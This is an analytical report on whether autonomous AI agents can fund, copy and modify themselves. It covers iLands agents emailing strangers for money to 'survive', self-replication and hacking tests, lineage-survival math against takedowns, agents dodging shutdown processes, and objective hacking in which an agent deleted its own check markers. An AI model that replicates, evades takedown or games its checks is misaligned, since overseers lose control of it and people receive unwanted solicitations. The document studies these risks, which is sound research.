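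The costs vary a great deal. According to Qu and colleagues, agent frameworks such as OpenClaw can be very expensive to run, while the developer of the model MiniMax M2.5 reports costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, a program running around the clock would spend about $168 a week on the model. Qu and colleagues also describe an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week from the platform that carried them, or about ten cents a post. That might have covered the agent's costs, but they don't report what those were, and one week is a short time.

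Running a shop requires an agent to make many small decisions whose effects add up. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost, let employees talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had eliminated most of the loss-making weeks.

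Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. These trials suggest that models are getting better at business fairly quickly. But AI researchers in an office are unusually friendly customers, and simulated earnings can't cover real server costs.

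Much less is known about Automaton. Conway Research's guide reports no earnings, and the only known payments are the server credits Wen gave the agents. Wen said they used up each $1,000 in "minutes". If that meant ten minutes, agents spending at that rate would need thirty accepted $200 jobs an hour to break even. Wen may have been describing many agents at once, or a short burst of development.

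### The iLands agents look for work

A much larger trial began on 27 July 2026 with the public launch of iLands, a platform where people can create AI agents without knowing how to program. A user gives the agent a name, a picture, a purpose and a personality, and it runs on a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The founders put the number of active agents at about 70,000, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of a September report in Nature. The platform's website showed more than 81,000 on 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Both numbers come from the company, and it isn't clear how much an agent has to do to count as active.

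Each agent has a budget of credits, which iLands calls tokens, and everything it does uses some of them. When the credits run out, the agent goes into a state called Deep Rest. SMARTmania's *AI agent chtěl začít vydělávat* explains that the agent keeps its memory and can carry on once somebody adds credits. The agent can earn credits by selling services to people or other agents, and its user can also buy them.

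iLands agents are therefore less independent than an automaton is meant to be, since one company runs the platform and keeps the accounts. But they do have to deal with the same problem of finding customers. Newmoney, a Greek business site, reports that iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, presents the platform as an experiment in whether agents can develop through contact with a real social and economic environment. The agents get limited resources and an incentive to earn, and have to work out for themselves how to get more.

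Many iLands agents found they could email strangers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, estimated he had received about 40 emails from the agents in a week. Sebo later told Nature that the number was more than 50. Most began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, either as a donation or as payment for work. One agent offered Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, a portrait for $20 and explained that the money would help it "survive".

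Agents also often offered their services to journalists. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes over a dozen messages that its author, a freelance writer, received in three days, mostly offering to do his research for about $25. The first came from an agent that had found a mistake on his website's error page. Koebler lists offers to fact-check an article for $20, to describe what is visible on street-view maps, and to explain, for a fee, what an AI agent is. He thinks nobody would ever pay for much of this.

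Few people seem to have bought what the agents were selling. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email from an agent called Yun, which had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its advertisement on iLands had brought in no orders in 26 days. Koebler notes that the agents often emailed about their lack of earnings, and one offered him a story about agents selling while almost nobody bought.

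A language model may invent such details to make a sales pitch more touching, so the emails alone are weak evidence. But the company's own figures also suggest that the agents don't cover their costs. Tang told Nature that users still bought about 80% of the agents' credits. Even if the agents had earned all the rest, they would have covered only about a fifth of their consumption. The true share may be lower, because some of the remaining credits could have been free credits from the platform, and payments between agents bring in no new money. A few agents may well break even, but iLands agents as a group are far from funding themselves.

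iLands agents don't need a person's approval to advertise, write to a stranger or accept a job, but most of them still can't support themselves. This is some evidence against Wen's claim that permission is the bottleneck. Wen could answer that the agents still don't have enough permission. For example, one publication that Yun considered had a policy against AI-written submissions. He could also say that characters put together by hobbyists are a poor sample of what a well-designed agent could earn, which seems fair. But an agent that is allowed to offer a service still needs people who want it.

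The users' purchases also weaken the idea that payment is a form of feedback, because a user who likes having an agent can keep it going even if nobody else wants what it produces. The agent's emails also take up recipients' time without their consent.

Tang apologised to Sebo. He wrote that the company had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but accepted that the burden on recipients was real. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was still working on limits to how often agents could write, ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person, and controls for ending contact. Koebler confirmed that the link was there and could block all iLands emails. Tedium's writer had asked the company for comment and received none.

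Lijin Chen, the platform's co-founder, told Nature that she hadn't expected agents to look for research partners and knew of no successful collaboration between an agent and a researcher. She said that iLands has several layers of protection but can't guarantee that agents will never behave maliciously, especially if users push them to. Tang may well be right that nobody told the agents to send these particular emails, but it isn't very surprising that some programs start writing to strangers for money when a company gives tens of thousands of them a shrinking budget, an email account and an incentive to earn.

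### Pip's $70

The best-documented earnings on iLands belong to an agent called Pip. On 9 September 2026, Pip emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge and Google DeepMind who studies machine minds. It said it was about 12 days old and offered portraits, voice recordings and web research. It wrote that it was looking for small paid jobs rather than help, and that it had enough credits for about two and a half months.

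Shevlin posted the email on X, where more than a million people saw it. Newmoney, relying on iLands, reports that one of them then gave Pip a $20 job, and that another paid $50 the next day for a description of what it is like to be an AI agent. SMARTmania instead reports that Shevlin himself paid the $50, for a two-page text about Pip's history and how it sees itself. Either way, the known total is about $70. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (2026) describes how its author, Conor Bronsdon, also saw the post and decided to email Pip.

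The customers who paid the $50 and the $8, nominally for writing, seem to have done so because the writer was an agent that had gone looking for work, and because that made a good story. They could have got an essay about life as an AI agent from any chatbot at almost no cost. Other agents have asked for money without offering a service. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes an email in which an agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to help fund its continued existence.

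This kind of income depends on emails from agents being rare. For all 70,000 agents to earn what Pip earned, people would have to give them $4.9 million in total and find the last email about as charming as the first. Sebo didn't answer any of the emails he received, partly because there were so many and partly because he didn't know how he should respond.

### Money from token speculation

Truth Terminal's fortune came from a cryptocurrency token that other people traded, and many developers have tried to repeat this on purpose. A developer typically issues a token linked to an agent and sells some of it to the public. The proceeds go into a treasury, a wallet whose money the agent is supposed to invest. People who buy the token are betting that its price will rise, perhaps because they think the agent will invest well or just because they expect others to think so.

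In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) reviewed over 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that carried an AI label and found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI systems for investing or trading on blockchains. They then examined ten well-known ones more closely. Only three actively traded with pooled money. The others gave advice, simulated trades or followed passive strategies such as lending.

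Even where an agent's wallet was public, Yu and colleagues couldn't verify whether the program or a person had started a given trade. They also interviewed the teams behind ElizaOS and Virtuals, two leading platforms for building such agents. The ElizaOS team said that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that most agents on its platform were basic connections to outside services, and that the successful ones had founders who knew how to trade. These answers are fairly credible because both companies would benefit from describing their agents more favorably.

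Yu and colleagues followed 11 treasuries on the blockchain Solana and 925,323 wallets that had held the corresponding tokens. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million in total, while the token holders had lost $191.7 million. Both figures include profits and losses from completed sales and changes in the value of tokens still held. The most successful 1% of the winning wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of all gains. The tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, while Solana's own currency fell by 54% from peak to trough during the study.

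A single project, Aiccelerate DAO, accounts for about $166 million of the $191.7 million loss, although it had fewer than 10,000 holders. This estimate comes from multiplying each project's average result by its number of holders. Losses were small for most people. The median holder of the token behind Eliza, the largest project, lost $3.93, and no project's median loss reached $30.

The method can also distort the totals. Yu and colleagues used each wallet's end-of-day balance, so they couldn't tell a purchase from a gift or a transfer. If someone received free tokens worth $1,000 and the price then collapsed, the calculation would show a loss of nearly $1,000, though that person had paid nothing. Yu and colleagues also give two different figures for the holders' combined gains at the peak, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion. All three authors work for cryptocurrency companies, Pantera Capital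 and Ava Labs. They interpret the results as signs of a young market rather than deliberate fraud, which is a relatively kind reading, though the results still reflect poorly on the industry.

Whether an agent breaks even depends more on its treasury than on its token holders. The study's profit figures don't subtract the cost of models and servers, so they can't be used to tell whether agents break even. Agents also can't necessarily spend the $34.3 million. Eliza's treasury was worth $23 million at its peak and about $139,000 at the end of November 2025. Investors valued Axelrod's token at up to $22.7 million, but its treasury never held more than $2,244.

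### Which income could last

If an agent with costs of $23 a day, as in the invented example, turned a speculative windfall into $1 million in stablecoins, it could live on the money for more than a century. It would need no sponsor, even though it would fail the break-even condition every week. A single lucky token might therefore do more for an agent's independence than years of freelance work. But the agent would have to sell near the peak and then spend the money only on its costs. Truth Terminal's holdings were once worth millions, but Yu and colleagues list only $17,485 under its management at the end of November 2025.

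An agent is unlikely to make its money last by trading. Yu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which most agents based on language models did worse over four months than an investor who bought and held the stocks in the Dow Jones index. Issuing new tokens is no more reliable as a regular source of income, because each token needs new buyers and the median buyer of earlier ones gained nothing.

Income from services has a better chance of covering an agent's costs, since a customer who gets something useful may come back. But the agent has to offer more than the language model it rents. Tangermann, whom iLands agents tried to sell articles to, points out that his publication could get AI-written text from ChatGPT for free. The same applies to most things that a general-purpose model can do alone. Wen expects self-funding agents to multiply as models get cheaper, but cheaper models also make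 it easier for customers to do without the agents, and lower the prices agents can charge.

An agent has an advantage over a human competitor because it has no rent to pay or family to feed and, if its developer has left, no owner who expects a profit. It can survive in a market where the price has fallen to the cost of doing the work, which would drive out most people and companies. To stay there, it would need customers who trust it and have some reason not to use the model directly, such as data the agent has collected, a tool it has built, or the convenience of not having to manage the job. The ElizaOS team suggests that people should supply private information and agents should act on it. That might well be profitable, but the agent would then depend on people for its knowledge, even if it no longer needed them to pay its server bill.

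## How an agent starts new instances and when a line of copies persists

An agent that earns more than it spends can use the difference to pay for a second instance. If a host then shuts down the first instance, the second can keep running, as long as it doesn't depend on the same host, model company or wallet.

### Copying the program, with or without the model

Apart from the language model, an agent program consists of code, settings, instructions and stored memories, which usually take up little space. An agent that rents its model can copy all of this to another server, and the copy then sends its requests to the same model company. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, point out that such a copy isn't really separate from the original, because both would stop if a company such as OpenAI shut down the server that runs their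 model.

To end this dependence, the agent must also copy the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so an agent running on one of those models would have to steal its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but running it requires expensive processors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives rental prices for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes, needs two processors that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B needs one, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day.

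A copy that rents its model needs only an ordinary server, like the $3-a-day one in the invented example, but it pays for every call to the model. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, an article about using OpenClaw, warns that an expensive model can easily cost $50 a day. A busy agent might therefore save money by running its own model, but an agent with few customers would be paying for an idle processor.

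As a compromise, a copy can rent an open model from one of several companies that offer it. The copy doesn't hold the weights, but it can change suppliers if one cuts it off.

### What a child receives from its parent

Qu and colleagues describe a new instance that receives the old one's keys, policies and memory and resumes its work, much like a backup restored on another computer. Because each instance passes on its private key, a thief who breaks into any one of them can take the money of them all. An automaton's child, by contrast, starts with its own wallet and a new genesis prompt.

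Qu and colleagues describe three ways to divide the money among parent, child and developer. With independent wallets, each instance keeps what it earns, and the developer neither receives income from the children nor controls them. With a shared wallet, all instances pay into and spend from one account that the developer set up. The developer profits from all of them and can limit their work or growth by withdrawing the money. With dual wallets, each instance pays its own costs from a private wallet. Once the balance passes a set level, the instance transfers part of the surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer. Qu and colleagues call this transfer taxation, though a company would call it a dividend.

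They expect shared and dual wallets to appear first because these pay the developer. That seems likely, and it would mean that the first lineages have a developer who wants them to continue and, if the wallet is shared, can also stop them.

Wen's plan for automatons is similar to the dual-wallet arrangement, except that the child's payments go to its parent. If a host shuts down the parent and nobody else has its key, the child's payments would still arrive at the parent's address, but no one could spend them.

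### Alby's "child" bot

Alby, a company that makes bitcoin wallet software, announced in 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had become the first to start a "child" bot and pay for its own infrastructure. The agent used the Lightning network, a system for small, fast bitcoin payments, to pay PayPerQ for the use of language models and LNVPS for rented servers. The child presumably ran on a rented model, so the agent copied only the program.

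Somebody first had to install OpenClaw and arrange a way to pay. In Alby's general instructions, a person connects a Lightning wallet and gives the agent a connection string, a kind of password that lets it make payments from that wallet. If the experiment followed these steps, the agent was spending bitcoin that a person had put in the wallet and could still move.

Alby has an interest in the story, and it is hard to check whether this agent was the first. But the purchase is plausible, and it shows that a program can buy a server from some companies, a step Wen considered a major obstacle. It doesn't show that the child could support itself, because Alby's claim is about what the agent bought, not what it earned. A child without an income lasts only until the money its parent gave it runs out.

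### Tests of replication

Researchers have tested replication more systematically, though they usually give the agent a computer to copy itself to rather than asking it to earn the money for one. In 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University told two agents to replicate themselves on the machine they were already running on. The agent that used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five out of ten trials, and the one that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine. Neither agent refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the agent tried to fix a suspected conflict between programs and stopped running because it shut down its own language model.

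The paper calls this crossing a red line, which seems too strong, because the model's files were already on the machine and the agent had permission to use it. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made the task somewhat harder by requiring the agents to copy themselves to a separate target. Eleven of 32 models managed this in at least one of ten trials. The success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (individual weights), which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The agents again had access to the target, so they didn't need to buy it or break into it.

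The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests more of the steps a real agent would have to take. Its benchmark RepliBench, published in 2025, includes tasks such as passing the identity checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and keeping access to them.

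RepliBench is more relevant to self-funding agents than the Fudan tests because it includes buying compute. But its tasks are simplified, and it scores them separately. A real agent would have to complete them one after another, and with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would have only a 13% chance of completing all four. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AISI also had no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously.

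A test at Shanghai AI Laboratory came closer to an actual takedown. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, told agents to keep a service available on a cluster (a group of computers that work as one system) while an automatic process kept shutting down the service's instances. The instruction didn't mention replication, but an agent could succeed only by setting up a separate deployment that the process would leave alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs without its extended-thinking mode and in 40% with it. Fourteen of the 21 model configurations never did it.

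Most of the unsuccessful agents could start new instances but put them in the wrong place. Mistral Small started new instances in every run, but always inside the old deployment, where the process could shut them down again. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20% of runs, though it tried to expand beyond three instances in 80%. The agents could create deployments on the cluster without paying, which made the task easier than it would be for a self-funding agent. But all the models tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better.

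Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran the most demanding test. Their agents had to break into another computer, install an open model and the agent program there, and get the copy to answer requests. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs that produced a working copy, leaving out refusals |
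|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

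Leaving out refusals raises the success rate of some models considerably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs and produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But refusals offer little protection with an open model, because its user can remove them by further training.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a computer in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. They stopped the experiment after the third copy. This shows that repeated replication is possible, but we can't estimate how often it would work from one successful run. In a more controlled version with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

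The researchers had made the targets easy. Each had a single simple security flaw, no defences, login details that the agent could find, and suitable processors. The agent also knew the target's name. On the open internet it would have to find such machines itself, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

A self-funding agent could rent a computer instead of breaking into one, so the more useful figure is how often agents got a copy working once they had full control of the target. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 runs (83%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 (57%). For the best agents, installing a model on a new computer is therefore no longer the main difficulty, though paying for the computer may well be.

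### When new instances outpace takedowns

Suppose each instance in a lineage starts new working instances at an average rate of *a* per day, and hosts, providers or authorities take down each instance at an average rate of *b* per day. If these events happen randomly and independently, a lineage of *N* instances gains *aN* and loses *bN* a day on average, so a lineage that starts with one instance will average e^((*a* − *b*)*t*) instances after *t* days. This average grows only if *a* is greater than *b*, which is the condition Qu and colleagues set for level 3.

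A lineage that grows on average can still die out, because a host may shut down the founder before it has any children. Let *q* be the probability that the line of a single founder eventually dies out. The next thing that happens to the founder is either a takedown, with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), or the start of a child, with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). After a takedown, the line is extinct. After the start of a child, there are two instances, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore:

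*q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*) + [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] × *q*²

Multiplying by *a* + *b* and rearranging gives (*q* − 1)(*aq* − *b*) = 0, so *q* is either 1 or *b*/*a*. The smaller solution is the correct one, because the probability that the line has died out by a given day starts at zero and rises towards it. If *a* is greater than *b*, the probability of extinction is therefore *b*/*a*. If *a* is equal to or less than *b*, extinction is certain, even when the two rates are equal and the average size of the line stays constant.

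With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.08, an instance on average lasts 12.5 days and starts 1.25 others. The line of one founder nevertheless dies out with a probability of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Much of this risk comes early, since 44% of founders stop running before they start another instance. If a developer starts ten instances, the probability that all ten lines die out is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

### How a surplus becomes a spawn rate

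If an agent buys its own computing, its surplus limits its spawn rate *a*. Suppose an instance earns $2 a day more than it spends, and a child costs $20 including its starting money. The instance can then pay for one child every ten days, so its spawn rate is at most 0.10 a day. To exceed a takedown rate of 0.08 a day, it needs a surplus of more than 0.08 × $20 = $1.60 a day. An agent that only breaks even can't replace any instance it loses.

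Even a surplus of $2 a day may not be enough if each instance has its own wallet. Suppose an instance starts with no savings beyond its running costs, saves for ten days to start a second instance, and loses everything if a host shuts it down, because the only copy of its key was on the server. Its chance of surviving the ten days is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. If it survives, there are then two instances, and otherwise there are none, so the average is 0.9. The lineage shrinks, even though $2 a day would seem to pay for more new instances than takedowns remove.

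The simple formula leaves this out because it assumes a child is equally likely to start at any moment, while an agent that saves up has to survive until it can pay for one. The lineage grows only if more than half of the instances live that long, which requires a surplus of about $2.31 a day. If the instances share a wallet, an instance's savings remain available after it ends, and a surplus of more than $1.60 a day would be enough on average.

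A developer who takes a share of the money makes growth harder. If a quarter of the $2 goes to the developer, the remaining $1.50 pays for at most 0.075 children a day, which is less than *b*. The lineage could then cover its costs and earn its developer a profit while dying out. For the lineage to grow, the developer would have to take less than a fifth, or collect only after the instance had paid for a child. Failed attempts also make growth harder, since *a* includes only children that work.

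Copying the model's weights improves *b* but worsens *a*. It removes the risk that a model company cuts off the child, but renting the processor that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $168 to $336 a week. An instance with a surplus of $2 a day would have to save for at least 84 days to pay for one week. The surplus might be larger without bills for model calls, but agents that earn as little as those on iLands could not afford many such children.

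An agent that breaks into computers pays no rent for them, so money doesn't limit its *a*. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect a break-in. If defenders removed each copy as soon as they detected it, *b* would be about 0.07, and a copy would need to find one new machine every two weeks. That could be difficult, because few servers on the internet have suitable processors, and an owner may notice rather quickly that somebody else is using them at full load. The detection figure is from 2024 and covers break-ins in general.

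### Takedowns that remove every copy

The calculation for ten founders assumes that they fail independently. If they all rent from one provider, a single decision by that provider can stop them all. Suppose that 0.07 of the daily takedown rate of 0.08 comes from the provider removing instances one at a time, and 0.01 from a ban on the whole lineage. Each instance is as likely to go down as before, and the average size of the lineage still grows by 2% a day. But a ban now comes after 100 days on average, and the chance of avoiding one for a year is e^(−3.65), or less than 3%.

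That chance is the same whether the lineage has ten founders or a thousand. The lineage is certain to die out eventually, even though *a* is greater than *b*. The average size keeps growing only because the few lineages that happen to escape the ban become very large. Someone who counts a lineage's spawns and takedowns in a good month could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

Existing designs have several such weak points, including Automaton's single host and any rented model that its developer can withdraw. A price change can also affect all copies at once. According to Hugging Face's article, Anthropic bans customers who use its subscriptions with OpenClaw, so OpenClaw users have to pay for each call instead. If a lineage had relied on the cheaper subscriptions, losing them would shrink every copy's surplus and so lower *a*.

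A shared wallet preserves the savings of an instance that stops running, but it also lets the developer or a thief take the whole lineage's savings. Copies with the same instructions and memories are likely to fall for the same trick, so differences between copies could help a lineage last.

Copies also compete for customers. If each additional instance reduces every instance's daily surplus by one cent, a surplus of $2 falls to $1.60 with 40 more instances. At that point, even with a shared wallet, new instances only just replace the ones that go down, and the lineage stops growing. The copies could look for other customers, and could spread over several hosts, models and wallets so that they don't all go down at once. But each additional host or model takes work to set up and test, and separate wallets need separate reserves, so a child would cost more and *a* would fall again.

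## How agents change themselves and how earnings select among copies

Identical copies of an agent repeat its mistakes. If clients reject the original's reports, they will reject the copies' reports too, and all of them will run out of money. A lineage can avoid this if an instance changes itself, or if its instances already differ and the more profitable kind starts more copies and so becomes more common.

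### What an agent program can change

| Part | Example of a change | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Saving a note that a client dislikes long reports | A file to write in |
| Instructions | Adding "check every figure twice" to the prompt | Permission to edit the prompt |
| Tools | Writing a script that reads invoices | A command line |
| Code | Making the loop try each job three times | Access to its own source code, and a restart |
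| Choice of model | Switching to a cheaper model | A second supplier |
| Weights | Training an open model further on past jobs | A copy of the weights, and expensive processors |

A language model itself changes only when its weights change. Most self-modifying agents, including Automaton, leave the weights alone and rewrite the text and software around the model. Memory is the easiest part to change. An agent that saves its experiences may behave differently next month even though nobody, including the agent, decided to change anything.

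### One change, from proposal to rollback

Qu and colleagues describe self-improvement as a cycle in which the agent observes its results, proposes an update, tests it, deploys it, monitors the effects and rolls it back if necessary. Suppose an agent translates product descriptions and clients accept 80% of its work. It reads its records and finds that many rejected translations gave measurements in inches. It writes a new instruction to convert them, then tries the new version on 60 old jobs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do no damage. If the results are better, it installs the new version and keeps a copy of the old one. Over the next few weeks it monitors its profits, rejections and any platform bans, and restores the old version if these get worse.

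A test on 60 jobs measures an agent's acceptance rate only roughly. An agent with a true rate of 80% will score anywhere from about 70% to 90% in most tests of that size, so it can easily miss an improvement to 85% or install a change that does harm. At $4 per attempt, the test also costs $240, which an agent with a surplus of $2 a day would need four months to save.

Qu and colleagues warn that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage abilities it already had. For example, the translator's new instruction might also make it convert shoe sizes. Restoring the old instruction doesn't bring back clients who have left. If a change breaks the loop itself, the agent can no longer detect the problem, so another program has to restart the old version.

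### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will make it better at its task. The idea stayed theoretical because such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

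The system starts with one coding agent, a short program around the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent reads the records of its own failures on a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature for itself, and edits its own code to add it, which produces a new agent. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it runs and can still edit code. The system then picks the next parent from the archive and repeats the process.

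The system can choose any agent as a parent, but an agent's chance of being chosen rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. Letting mediocre agents have children is useful when a change improves performance only in combination with a later one. In the line that led to the best agent, performance fell and recovered twice.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of programming problems from real software projects, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best of 80 agents was probably also lucky, but luck can't account for a gain of 30 percentage points on a test of about 200 tasks. Two simpler versions of the system did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept only the latest agent.

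The agents learned to replace a single passage in a file, where the first agent had to overwrite the whole file, and to make several attempts and let a language model choose the best. These improvements also worked with models that the system hadn't used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the improved one 59.5%. A self-funding agent could therefore keep its improvements when it changed models.

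But the Darwin Gödel Machine was a breeding programme that researchers designed and paid for. One run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, had significant model-call costs. The agents could change their own code but not the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents. Two other self-modifying systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes into account how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

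### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also wanted the agents in their system to find a way to stop false reports of tool use. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to deal with a very long text, it sometimes falsely reported using a tool, for example by writing that it had run some tests and all of them had passed.

To measure progress, the researchers had the program add markers to its records whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent in the archive made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. This kept the check from detecting imitated tool calls but didn't solve the problem.

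Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. The change may have been a careless clean-up rather than an attempt to cheat, since the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent and the new version recorded the same information in a tidier format. The scoring rule would have rewarded the change whether or not the agent meant to cheat, and in a longer run the agent's perfect score would have made it a likely parent. Such hacking was more common when the agents could see the checking code, which suggests that some of it was more deliberate.

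The researchers discovered the trick by looking at what the agent had changed. When a self-funding agent's developer has left, nobody checks its changes this way, and its score is its wallet balance. Other computers keep the record of that balance, so the agent can't raise it by deleting a marker, but it can still get paid for bad work, which is the same kind of mistake from the client's point of view.

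### How agents lose safe behaviour

A change can also make an agent less safe while raising its score, and people can miss the loss of safety because the test measures only the score. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in agents that changed their memory, tools, workflow (the order of their steps) or weights.

In one experiment, an agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B saved the strategies it learned over three rounds of programming tasks. It refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before the tasks, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. Nobody had changed the model or told it to be less careful. Protected files like Automaton's wouldn't prevent this, since saved notes can change what the model does even when the rules stay the same word for word.

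Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented records of past jobs, such as a service agent's notes showing that customers who got refunds left good ratings. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had worked before, even when it harmed the customer or the business. Because the records were invented, this figure shows how models react to records like these, not how often they would acquire them.

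An agent might pick up a bad habit when it is rewarded for a bad decision. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 its behaviour had suddenly become much worse. An agent that lives on its income could just as easily learn the opposite lesson, such as that refusing every refund leaves it with more money.

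In the workflow experiment, an automatic procedure improved a coding agent's workflow by having it make three separate attempts and choose the best, much like one of the improvements that Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine found. The share of harmful requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. If the attempts were statistically independent and the agent refused only when all three did, we would expect a refusal rate of 0.363³, or 4.8%. The drop is therefore about what we should expect from a step that picks the most complete answer, because a refusal looks like the least complete one.

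The agents were careless with tools from the start. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused in only 7.3% of cases. Training on exercises they had generated themselves also made models less safe, even though the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful.

Simple repairs helped only partly. Telling the agent to use its memories only for reference raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. An instruction to check projects for safety raised the 7.3% figure to 69%. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 models. An agent could also require every update to pass a test of refusals. That would probably catch many of these problems, but testing costs money and brings in none, so an agent that judges its updates by profit has a reason to skip it.

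### Better means or a different goal

Suppose a developer tells an agent to earn money by translating documents accurately. The agent might switch to a cheaper model that translates just as well, which would improve how it pursues its goal. It might also delete the word "accurately" from its instructions, which would change the goal itself. Both are edits to text or settings, and a log of changes would record them in much the same way.

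An agent is harder to classify if it keeps the instruction but stops checking its translations because it has noticed that clients rarely complain. Its written goal is the same, but it now pursues payment, and accuracy only where somebody would notice. Similarly, the service agent in the refund example still had the task of helping customers but had started to work for ratings.

Qu and colleagues describe agents that can update their strategies, tools and code. A developer could try to protect an agent's goal from such updates by making it impossible to edit. But an agent may be able to evade restrictions on changing itself by building a different agent. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with showing this in 2013. An automaton that writes a child's first prompt has such an opportunity, even if it has to pass on its three laws.

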